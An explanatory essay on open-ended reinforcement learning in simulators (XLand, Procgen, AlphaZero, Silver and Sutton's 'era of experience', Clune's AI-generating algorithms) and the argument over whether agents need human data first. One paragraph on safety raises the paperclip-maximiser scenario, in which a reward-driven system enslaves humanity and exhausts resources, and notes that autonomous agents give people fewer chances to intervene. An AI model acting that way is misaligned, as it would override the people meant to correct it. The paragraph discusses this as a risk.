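# Open-ended reinforcement learning in simulated environments as a route to general agents

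## What open-ended training in simulated environments means

Open-ended training in simulated environments is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error inside a simulator, usually something like a video game, while the supply of tasks keeps growing and changing. The agent observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some researchers think an agent trained on a wide enough range of tasks could become generally capable and handle tasks it never saw in training. They also think it could do this without first learning from human text, which is how large language models start. Others doubt that skill in simulated worlds leads to broader ability, or think an agent needs a good deal of human knowledge before it can learn much by trial and error.

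### Reinforcement learning in one small example

This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulator that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind. In a simple XLand task, the agent is the only player in a walled 3D landscape, and its goal is to be near a purple sphere. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a first-person image of the scene plus a statement of the goal, and picks an action, such as moving forward or turning. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, in practice a neural network. After each action, the simulator works out what happens next and gives a reward of 1 if the agent is near the sphere at that moment and 0 if not. The run, called an episode, ends after 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

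Training tries to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A policy that takes a slower route to the sphere therefore scores a little worse than one that heads straight for it. In XLand, a late player also loses reward because it spends fewer steps near the sphere. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, so the return would not favour crossing a room to get a later one.

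The network's weights start out random, and so does its behaviour. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to a high return become more likely. Early on this depends on luck, because if random wandering never reaches the sphere, every episode returns zero and the algorithm can't tell which actions to make more likely. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem, and much of the argument over human data stems from it.

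Difficulty also depends on what the agent can see. If the player is right next to the sphere, standing still is a perfect policy, but if the sphere is behind a wall, the player has to search, remember which paths it has tried, and perhaps intercept the sphere if it rolls away. An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations leave out part of the world's state. Murphy gives the example of a maze where an agent that sees a door could be in many different locations, each requiring a different action. Such an agent needs some form of memory.

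### Generated worlds and held-out tests

An agent that always has to reach the same sphere in the same room can succeed by memorising a route. The usual way to prevent this is procedural generation, in which an algorithm creates the worlds or tasks, so that each episode can be different. The task space is the set of everything the generator can produce. Researchers hold some tasks out of training and test the agent on them to see whether it has learned a skill or only memorised a route.

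Testing on data not seen in training is routine in most of machine learning, but reinforcement learning was slow to adopt it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that popular benchmarks, including the Atari video games, score a policy on the same environment it trained on. Policies that score well on these benchmarks can fail after a slight change to the environment, sometimes just a new random seed for the starting position.

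In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much agents overfit to their training levels. They built Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels, and for each game trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels before testing them on unseen ones. Agents trained on few levels did far better on those than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels, which is a lot of practice for a simple arcade game. In another experiment, the levels came in a fixed order, as in an ordinary video game. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Because each agent trained on only one game, these experiments don't show how it would perform on the other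 fifteen.

Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does on its first attempt at a new task, with no training on it beforehand, such as finding the sphere in an unfamiliar building. Few-shot performance is how well it does after a few attempts while the network's weights stay fixed, such as going straight to the sphere on its third visit. Because the weights are fixed, any improvement has to come from the agent's memory of earlier attempts. Few-shot gains are more interesting evidence for some purposes because they show an agent learning during the test. Neither term applies if researchers resume training on the new task, which changes the weights and is called fine-tuning.

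### What makes a process open-ended

Open-ended training needs more than an endless supply of environments, because a generator can produce rooms forever without producing one worth learning from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal definition of open-endedness. It involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts of any kind, such as tasks, policies or aircraft designs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

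- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance. If the observer stopped learning now, something harder to predict would always lie ahead.
- Learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues give a television showing random static as an example of something that isn't open-ended. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

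AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, meets the definition of open-endedness. The artifacts are the successive policies its training produced, which play winning moves that professionals would have thought improbable. People who study those moves do better against the program, but further training keeps producing policies that beat even those people.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the length of time considered. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues count the Adaptive Agent, a DeepMind agent trained in a successor to XLand, as open-ended for about a month, after which novelty levelled off because the task space and the network were too limited. They exclude language models trained on a fixed dataset, since an observer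 who had modelled the dataset would have nothing left to discover.

Other researchers have taken the definition up: *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, includes an argument that the method qualifies. But nowhere does the definition mention the agent getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object on just this ground. An agent could go on producing novel and learnable policies, they argue, without picking up any information that improves its performance. Their alternative is a quantity called the bit-equivalent, the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn an expected reward of ρ:

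B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average.

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action, and I for the mutual information between them, meaning how much the choice reflects those facts. The "inf" picks out the smallest value that will do. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

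So far Zhu and Van Roy have worked this out only for bandits, very simple environments in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a noisy reward. A bandit with ten actions doesn't qualify as open-ended, because identifying one action out of ten takes a small, fixed amount of information however long the agent plays. Their example that does qualify resembles an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value, of which about one in six adds to the reward and the rest subtract from it. The agent can always find another good switch, and doing so takes new information. Although a 3D world with rolling spheres is far more complex than a bandit, the objection still applies there. An agent can meet the Hughes definition without becoming more capable, and only test scores can show whether it has.

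### From one game to many

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) recounts that games have been a testing ground for AI since the 1950s. The current line of work starts with a suite of Atari games that researchers released in 2013. Neural networks soon learned to play these games from the screen image, and played some of them better than people. AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016, and in 2019 OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. These were successes at one game at a time. The layout or the opponent might change between training and testing, but the goal stayed the same, and Stooke and colleagues note that an agent could fail completely if the goal changed.

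OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was an early attempt to break out of this. It put a thousand environments, mostly small browser games, behind a single interface in which the agent sees pixels and operates a keyboard and mouse. The aim was one agent that could use its experience of earlier games to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Jack Clark (2016) announced the launch in *Issue 19* of his newsletter and predicted that environments and computation would displace static datasets as the focus of strategic competition in AI. Early agents learned Pong and some racing games, but random exploration failed on some browser tasks, so the team fell back on behaviour cloning, training a network to copy what people did. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser agent, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the whole period of training on games was "a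 misstep", because rewards were too sparse and agents needed a language model's representations first. The XLand team kept the same aim but generated games instead of collecting them. Its games all shared the same controls and physics, so that skill in one had a fair chance of helping in the next. More recent agents have returned to commercial games, but are now built on pretrained models.

### Three levels of generality

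People in this field use "general" for different achievements, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. The most modest achievement is competence across one task space. XLand's held-out games test this. The agent plays Capture the Flag without having trained on it, but the objects, physics and controls are familiar. Procgen's unseen levels test the same thing on a smaller scale.

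A harder standard is competence in environments that played no part in the agent's training. The SIMA Team test for this with ASKA, a Viking survival game whose visuals, menus and mechanics are new to their agent, and with 50 tasks in the building game Minecraft. ASKA still shares resource gathering, crafting and combat with the games the agent trained on. Minecraft is so widely covered online that the language model inside the agent already contains a lot of information about it, as the team acknowledge. ASKA is the cleaner test because it was first released, in an early version, in 2024.

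The most ambitious claim is that agents could learn to do the range of work that people do. OpenAI described Universe as a way to train an agent on "any task a human can complete with a computer", and hoped that agents would eventually manage email or take paid piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Piecework would make a reasonable test, since strangers set the tasks and judge the results. Karpathy sets a higher standard, which is that an employer would choose the agent over an intern. A score on held-out XLand games doesn't measure how well an agent would do at piecework or against an intern.

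### How much of the agent comes from people

Agents in this literature also differ in how much they inherit from people. At one end of a rough scale, people supply only the rules of the simulator. XLand's agents are at this end because they train from scratch, with no weights learned from human text, images or recorded play.

Some methods use more human input, with people also supplying examples of what to do. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video before any reinforcement learning. Methods that use pretraining on language and images rely on the most human input. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, then adds recorded human play and reinforcement learning, so it draws on every kind of human input. If SIMA 2 does well in a new game, any of these could be the reason.

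Even environments at the "rules only" end contain human knowledge. XLand's designers chose solid objects in three colours and four shapes. They made the landscape tiles by hand and had the generator fit them together so that players could always get around. They built goals from relations that matter to people, such as being near, seeing and holding. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a Go program's discoveries make sense to human observers largely because humans invented the game. Commercial games contain far more human knowledge, since their trees give wood, their wood makes tools and their menus look like other menus. "From scratch" therefore describes an agent's weights, not its world. An agent in XLand can discover that holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one earns reward, but it can't discover that wood burns, because the simulator has no fire.

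## The case for learning from experience alone

Researchers who want agents to learn from experience alone accept that someone has to build the simulator, but they object to people showing the agent what to do. They think an agent that learns by copying will end up limited to what people already know. The best-known advocates are David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Jeff Clune, who was at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming when he wrote on the subject, reached a similar view partly by thinking about evolution.

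Proponents argue that human data holds only what humans have worked out, so a system that learns from it will eventually run out of things to learn. An agent that produces its own experience need not run out, they argue, if its world is complicated enough that earning reward takes many different abilities. They point to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that surpassed human play in Go and chess by playing against itself. This approach takes an enormous amount of computation, but they argue that computation keeps getting cheaper and that general methods that make good use of it have usually outperformed the alternatives in the long run.

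### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, grant that imitating people makes a model competent at a huge range of tasks, from writing poetry to diagnosing illness. But they argue that most of the data good enough to improve an already strong model has been used up or soon will be, and that human data doesn't contain theorems nobody has thought of yet. An agent that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and looking at the results, which an agent that only studies old texts can't do.

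Silver and Sutton see the same limit when people grade the agent's work. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, the agent learns to write recipes that look good to experts. If someone instead eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward depends on the cake itself. They call a reward grounded when it measures the results of the agent's actions. Without grounded rewards, they argue, an agent can't discover a strategy that its human judges would underrate.

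But a limit on what imitation can achieve doesn't necessarily limit systems that start with imitation and then learn in another way. Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning against a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that an agent can go far beyond the human data it began with, but no evidence that AlphaProof could have skipped the human proofs or would have done better without them.

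Silver and Sutton predict that experience will dwarf human data, but they also write that a small amount of human data may make a great deal of autonomous learning possible. The case for leaving human data out completely depends on that data doing lasting harm. They hint at such harm when they write that an agent that imitates human thought may inherit human errors, and that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thinking. But an agent with grounded rewards could presumably correct those errors through the same process that is supposed to teach it everything else. The ceiling argument is therefore a much stronger reason to add experience than to remove human text.

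### Why a rich world might be enough

An agent that doesn't get its abilities from human data needs another source for them. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that pursuing reward will produce them, and hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

A squirrel whose only reward is avoiding hunger needs many abilities to stay fed through the winter. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about the location. A good memory isn't rewarded directly, but it helps the squirrel avoid hunger. By the same reasoning, Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward hardly matters if the world is complicated enough. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects could begin by walking along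 beaches, then collect more by learning about tides, persuading people to help, or founding a company that quarries pebbles.

Silver and colleagues propose a single reward in one very complex environment, experienced as a continuous stream. They point out that an animal's life isn't divided into separate, labeled tasks. XLand differs somewhat from this proposal because it provides breadth by generating many short games. Clune suspects that the difference between many environments and one complex environment may turn out to be semantic.

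In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that it is repeated instead of being supported with specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because for any ability an animal has, one can think of a reward that the ability helps to obtain. The squirrel story would therefore fit almost any discovery about squirrels.

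The pebble example also conflates what a perfect collector would do with what a learner would discover. An actual learner gets its first rewards for picking up nearby pebbles, improves at that, and has no obvious reason to study geology, even if the best possible collector would own a quarry. Clune (2019) describes the general problem in *AI-GAs*, although he is on the same side of the larger argument. He writes that for very ambitious goals, chasing a score usually leads a search into a dead end. Rewarding engineers for devices that heat food faster would never have produced the microwave oven, which came from radar research. Nor could anyone breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because they would all score the same.

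Silver and colleagues answer that an agent has more to learn from than the reward itself. It can learn to predict future reward, which lets it learn from a promising situation before any reward arrives. It can also build a model of its world and plan with it, or watch what other agents do. They conjecture that powerful learners in complex worlds will succeed in practice, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

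### Whether a single number can express a goal

Reward in this scheme is a scalar, a single number at each step. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents have to balance several objectives at once, and that one number can't always capture the balance. Silver and colleagues had suggested combining the objectives in a weighted sum, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that this makes some sensible compromises impossible to select.

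A small example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies to choose from. The reckless one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the timid one scores 0 and 10, and the moderate one scores 4 and 4. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, their rewards are:

reckless: 10w  timid: 10(1 − w)  moderate: 4

For any value of w, either the reckless or the timid policy earns at least 5, so the moderate one never scores highest. A robot that received the two scores separately, as a vector, could apply any rule to them.

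A designer can avoid this difficulty and still use a scalar by rewarding the robot once, at the end of its run, with the smaller of its two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. The example is therefore a stronger objection to weighted sums than to scalar rewards in general. However, a scalar can't capture some preferences, and Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic ones, such as refusing to trade any safety for any amount of speed. More generally, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a step-by-step reward can express a set of preferences only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and one more. This excludes the preferences of anyone who finds two outcomes impossible to compare.

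This does not necessarily weaken the case for learning from experience. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) and Silver and colleagues both distinguish the question of which goals a reward can express from the claim that pursuing a reward produces intelligence. A scalar reward might fail to express everything people care about but still be enough to produce intelligent behaviour in a squirrel.

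Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument that bears more directly on generality. They argue that an agent that has only seen one reward signal has no basis for adapting when the signal changes, whereas an agent that tracks several objectives has been learning about all of them throughout. This is a fair objection to the lifelong pebble collector. It has less force against XLand, whose agents train on many stated goals, although the reward for each goal is still a single number.

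Evolution has, in a loose sense, one objective, reproduction, and it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. An artificial agent with a single reward might likewise develop internal signals of its own. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but say that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers would find it more practical to build in several objectives from the start. Their objection here is that a single reward is not the easiest way, which is a weaker claim than that it is not enough.

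Their worry about safety doesn't weaken in the same way. They note that the pebble collector looks a lot like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system built to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. In 2025, Silver and Sutton responded to this concern by sketching a reward function that adjusts to users' feedback, so that people could correct a bad goal long before it led to disaster, but they admit that this guarantees nothing. They also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

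### What AlphaZero proves

Before AlphaZero, people who wrote Go programs mostly treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it learned all of those skills as a unified whole. It found new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory, which researchers had never satisfactorily formalised. The same algorithm then learned chess and shogi, and its discoveries changed how people play.

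This is the advocates' best evidence. It shows that one very sparse reward can produce many sophisticated skills, and that an agent trained without human examples can outperform humans.

However, Go suits this method about as well as any problem could. Its rules are fully known, so the simulator is the game itself. Each game ends with a clear winner, and because the agent plays against itself, it always has an opponent of about the right strength. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single objective may be enough in such a constrained setting but doubt that it will be elsewhere. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, imagine a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. A simulated kitchen would only approximate real grease and children, and they suggest in a footnote that the reward might come from a person occasionally inspecting the kitchen.

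Clune objects that self-play makes the opponent stronger while the world stays the same. No amount of self-play in Go, he writes, will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because playing Go requires neither. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but each trained agent could play only the game it had practised.

Silver and Sutton concede most of this. They write that agents from what they call the era of simulation, which also covers Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2, never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of reality. Language models then achieved the breadth that those agents lacked, and most of the field turned to them. Silver and Sutton think that agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves in this shift, and they expect to recover it by connecting agents to real-world signals such as exam results, heart rates or energy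 consumption.

AlphaProof extends the AlphaZero result to a much richer subject, but a formal proof checker has the same convenient properties as a Go board, since it applies exact rules and returns a definite result. The method clearly works wherever a computer can check success exactly and with little computation. The AlphaZero result doesn't show whether the method also works where nobody can write such a check.

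### Clune's three pillars

The last premise is historical. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI came from methods with little built-in knowledge and a great deal of computation. In The Decoder's summary, people keep trying to program their own intuitions into machines, and data-driven systems keep overtaking the systems they build. Clune's example is computer vision. For years, researchers designed image features such as edge detectors by hand. From about 2012, neural networks that learned their own features did better.

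Clune wants to apply the lesson to AI research. In 2019, he observed that most researchers were inventing individual building blocks of intelligence and assuming, without saying so, that someone would later fit them together. He proposed instead an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the design as possible and rests on what he calls three pillars.

One approach is to learn the neural network's architecture, or layout. A search algorithm tries many layouts and keeps those that learn well. When Clune wrote, architectures found this way already held the best results on two highly competitive image-recognition benchmarks.

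Another approach is to learn the learning algorithm. An outer loop trains an agent on a distribution of tasks to help it learn new ones quickly. One version searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few ordinary training steps. Another trains a network with memory to learn a new task from a few examples.

The remaining pillar is to generate the environments, including the rewards that define success in them, in an order that suits what the agent can currently learn. Clune considers this the least understood pillar and probably the hardest. He tentatively suggests rewarding the generator when agents with earlier experience learn an environment faster than beginners but still have something to learn there.

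The scheme addresses a common complaint that reinforcement learning needs too much practice. Clune accepts the waste in the outer loop because the agent it produces should learn efficiently. Evolution was very slow and wasteful, but it produced people, who can learn to recognise a new disease from a handful of cases. Evolution is also his main reason for thinking the approach can work, because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it began with simple replicators.

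Evolution shows that such a process can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence that researchers could feasibly reproduce it. Evolution ran on a whole planet, where the physics didn't have to be programmed. Clune predicts that researchers can save orders of magnitude of computation by working out what environments contributed, but he doesn't estimate how much computation they would still need. He thought his approach was more likely than the hand-built one to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

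The bitter lesson also doesn't favour experience over text. In 2019 Clune contrasted his approach with assembling AI by hand, which isn't how large language models are made. They too use a general method that turns computation into ability, with few built-in assumptions about grammar or medicine. The lesson supports learning from experience alone only if one also assumes that text runs out, which is the argument about the ceiling on human data again. Clune himself would allow such data, and suggests giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it could set tasks from textbooks and online videos.

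### Simulation or the world itself

The advocates disagree about where the experience should come from. Clune calls AI-generating algorithms a bet on learning in simulated worlds. He sees no need for special techniques to transfer skills to reality, because a generally intelligent agent placed in a robot would quickly learn to operate in our world. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton place their hopes in long streams of real-world experience. They have since gone to separate companies with different plans.

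Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to have its agents learn inside simulations. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, describes its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence" through a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the April 2026 round, which valued the London company at $5.1 billion. Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Fortune (2026) found in company records that Silver had become a director only that January, after leaving DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts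 his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Raising a billion dollars for such a young company shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

Sutton left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* calls it a boutique firm that aims to build agents that learn in real time from experience instead of from large datasets. Oak Lab hopes that such an agent could one day run on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". He wants fundamentally new ideas instead of more adjustments.

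Sutton and Javed distrust simulators because of what they call the big world hypothesis. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of Silver's backers, the hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that it has to keep revising. The two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake".

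*Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, already contained part of this idea. It gives the example of an early human who might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and so need to know about polar bears or lions, and how to build with ice or mud. No brain could hold all the knowledge that might be useful across such lives, so each person has to learn what their own life requires. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a computation embedded in its world.

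If the hypothesis is right, an agent that stops learning when it leaves the simulator will keep encountering things that were not in the simulator. Oak Lab therefore wants the network itself to keep changing throughout its life. The known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop.

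This doesn't quite refute Clune, because his simulator can be simpler than the world as long as it is complex enough to produce an agent that learns well. That agent could then learn about things the simulator left out, such as lions, when it met them. Sutton and Javed could answer that how an agent learns also adapts to the environments it trained in. An agent trained in worlds with simple, reliable physics may have learned to draw conclusions too quickly for a more complicated and less predictable one. This is an empirical question that tests in unfamiliar environments could settle.

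Learning in the real world is slow. Silver and Sutton observe that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, and they count this as a possible safety benefit because it may slow down an AI that is improving itself. But it is a serious handicap for training agents. AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because a computer checked them, while an agent that has to wait for the world to respond will make far fewer attempts.

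## The case for starting from human data, and the doubt that simulated skill generalises

A simulator gives an agent far more attempts than the real world does, but for some tasks even that isn't nearly enough. This is the main reason many researchers who value simulated environments still think human data has to come first. They expect reinforcement learning to work only on an agent that already has some idea of what to do. Other researchers suspect that, whether or not an agent starts from human data, practice in a simulator makes it good at that simulator's tasks and little else.

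### Finding the first reward

Suppose a game gives a reward only if the agent makes ten correct choices in a row, with twenty options each time. An untrained agent picks at random, so its chance of success is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. At a thousand attempts a second, it would need more than 300 years on average to earn its first reward, and until then it would have no reward to learn from. If the agent had enough prior knowledge to make each choice correctly half the time, its chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in a thousand, and it would earn its first reward in about a second on average.

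With this prior knowledge, the agent still fails 999 times out of a thousand, but it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it, because each success makes the right choices more likely next time. The advantage grows with the length of the task. With twenty choices instead of ten, the random agent needs about 10²⁶ attempts and the agent with prior knowledge needs about a million. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of the game Snake, where the snake takes longer to find an apple by chance on a larger grid, and learning slows exponentially as rewards become sparse.

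The calculation assumes that nothing before the tenth choice earns a reward. If the game rewarded each correct choice separately, the random agent would need about 20 attempts per choice, or 200 in total, and the agent with prior knowledge would need about 20 in total. Prior knowledge would then save some time, but it would not be indispensable. The exploration argument therefore applies to tasks with long gaps between rewards, and people who want to train from scratch can answer it by shortening those gaps, for example by setting easier tasks first.

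*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) provides evidence that this can work. Its agent learned a fairly long game without human data. It crafted armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth level of a dungeon, reaching 71% of the highest possible return after 20 billion steps. But that return was 162 points, so the game evidently gives rewards many times along the way. A version with one reward at the bottom of the dungeon would be a much harder test of the argument.

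Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out a formal version of the argument for language models. They measure how well a starting model covers good answers:

C = the largest value, over prompts x and answers y, of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and π\* is the best policy's. If the best policy in the ten-choice game always plays the correct sequence, C is about 10¹³ for the random agent and 1,024 for the agent with prior knowledge. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model grows at least as fast as C, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalises drifting from the starting model.

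Their result also shows that the number of answers someone has to grade need not depend on C, because an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can need only a few grades. But it can't avoid the computation needed to find those answers. The proof covers a simplified class of models, and under some further assumptions, an algorithm that explores one step at a time needs good coverage only of single steps. In the ten-choice game, that would mean a factor of 20 instead of 10¹³, which again is the difference between getting feedback along the way and getting it at the end.

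### What pixels leave out

The other argument for human data is that pixels and rewards alone do not teach an agent what things mean to people. The first SIMA agent learned to follow instructions such as "Go to the campfire". An agent that has only pixels and rewards could learn to recognise the orange flicker and walk towards it, but not that people cook on campfires, sleep beside them and put them out before leaving. If someone asked it to get the camp ready for a cold night, it would have no reason to connect the request with the fire.

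Shunyu Yao, who built some early language-model agents, makes a similar point about text games in *The Second Half*. Before making a move, a person who enters a dungeon reasons that it is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that, with none in sight, a locked chest might hold one. This reasoning is why people do reasonably well at games they have never played. Yao thinks reinforcement learning researchers spent decades on algorithms, and later on environments, while neglecting the prior knowledge that mattered most. OpenAI's plan to turn the digital world into a set of environments produced strong agents for single domains, but he says that they didn't transfer to others and that the plan never came close to solving web navigation.

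An advocate of learning from experience could reply that an agent in a simulator with cold nights and raw food would soon discover, by using fires, what they do and why they are worth having. It still wouldn't know that the word "campfire" refers to a fire, or know any of the customs that people attach to fires, because those are facts about people. The argument from meaning therefore shows that an agent meant to work for people needs human data at some stage, but not that the human data has to come first.

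The fact that animals get by without reading anything is also weak evidence against starting from human data. Dwarkesh Patel raised the example of animals with Andrej Karpathy on Sutton's behalf. According to Patel's transcript, Karpathy answered that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. He credited evolution with this ability and called pretraining a "crappy evolution", the version engineers can carry out. Patel objected that a three-gigabyte genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must supply a way of learning instead. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning, and that the way of learning is the part worth having.

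### Language first or recorded play first

People who want to start from human data disagree about which data to use. Karpathy and Yao would start with a language model. Yao concedes that this isn't enough for an agent that has to act, because controlling a computer or playing a video game is so unlike internet text. When he fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to play text games in 2019, it needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to get better at one game, and the skill didn't carry over to new ones. He attributes later progress to letting the model reason in words before it acts.

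Yao's explanation for why reasoning helps an agent is that a model trained on language has already learned which thoughts tend to be useful, though he admits this explanation is only intuitive. In classical reinforcement learning, adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions looks like a terrible idea, because there is no end to them and none of them changes the world. They are like empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, picking at random earns half a million on average, but adding an infinite number of empty boxes reduces that to nothing.

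Other researchers want agents to learn from recordings of behaviour before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent, which learned from online video, took this approach, as does much of robotics. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulators. The imitation stage uses first-person video of people's activities and recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Vedder credits both kinds of data for the ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control robots on basic tasks without further training. He also points out that these recordings are scarce because robotics has no equivalent of the internet to draw on.

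Each kind of data helps with a different part of the ten-choice game. A language model can predict that the weapon is probably in the chest, which rules out most plans, but it can't predict how far to move the mouse. An agent trained on recorded play is likely to move the mouse sensibly, but it may not have learned why the player opened the chest. The SIMA Team combine the two kinds of data because language models never learned to act or to predict the results of their actions.

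None of these people think human data is sufficient. According to Vedder, language models now use most of their training computation in reinforcement learning environments, partly because imitation alone teaches a model to guess confidently. Human data gives models a starting point from which the environments become useful.

### How human priors narrow the search

Prior knowledge speeds up the search by making most options unlikely, but sometimes the right option is among them. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that uses a language model's suggestions as a fixed policy explores too little, because the suggestions don't account for how the agent's particular environment behaves.

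In the ten-choice game, human habits still help an agent if they mislead it badly on one choice, but it can do worse than random guessing if they mislead it on half of them. If the habits are right half the time on nine choices and badly misleading on the tenth, the agent still does better than a random one unless its chance of getting the tenth choice right is below about one in 20 billion. If the habits mislead on five of the ten, so that the agent gets each of those right only once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts to win, roughly 3,000 times as many as random guessing.

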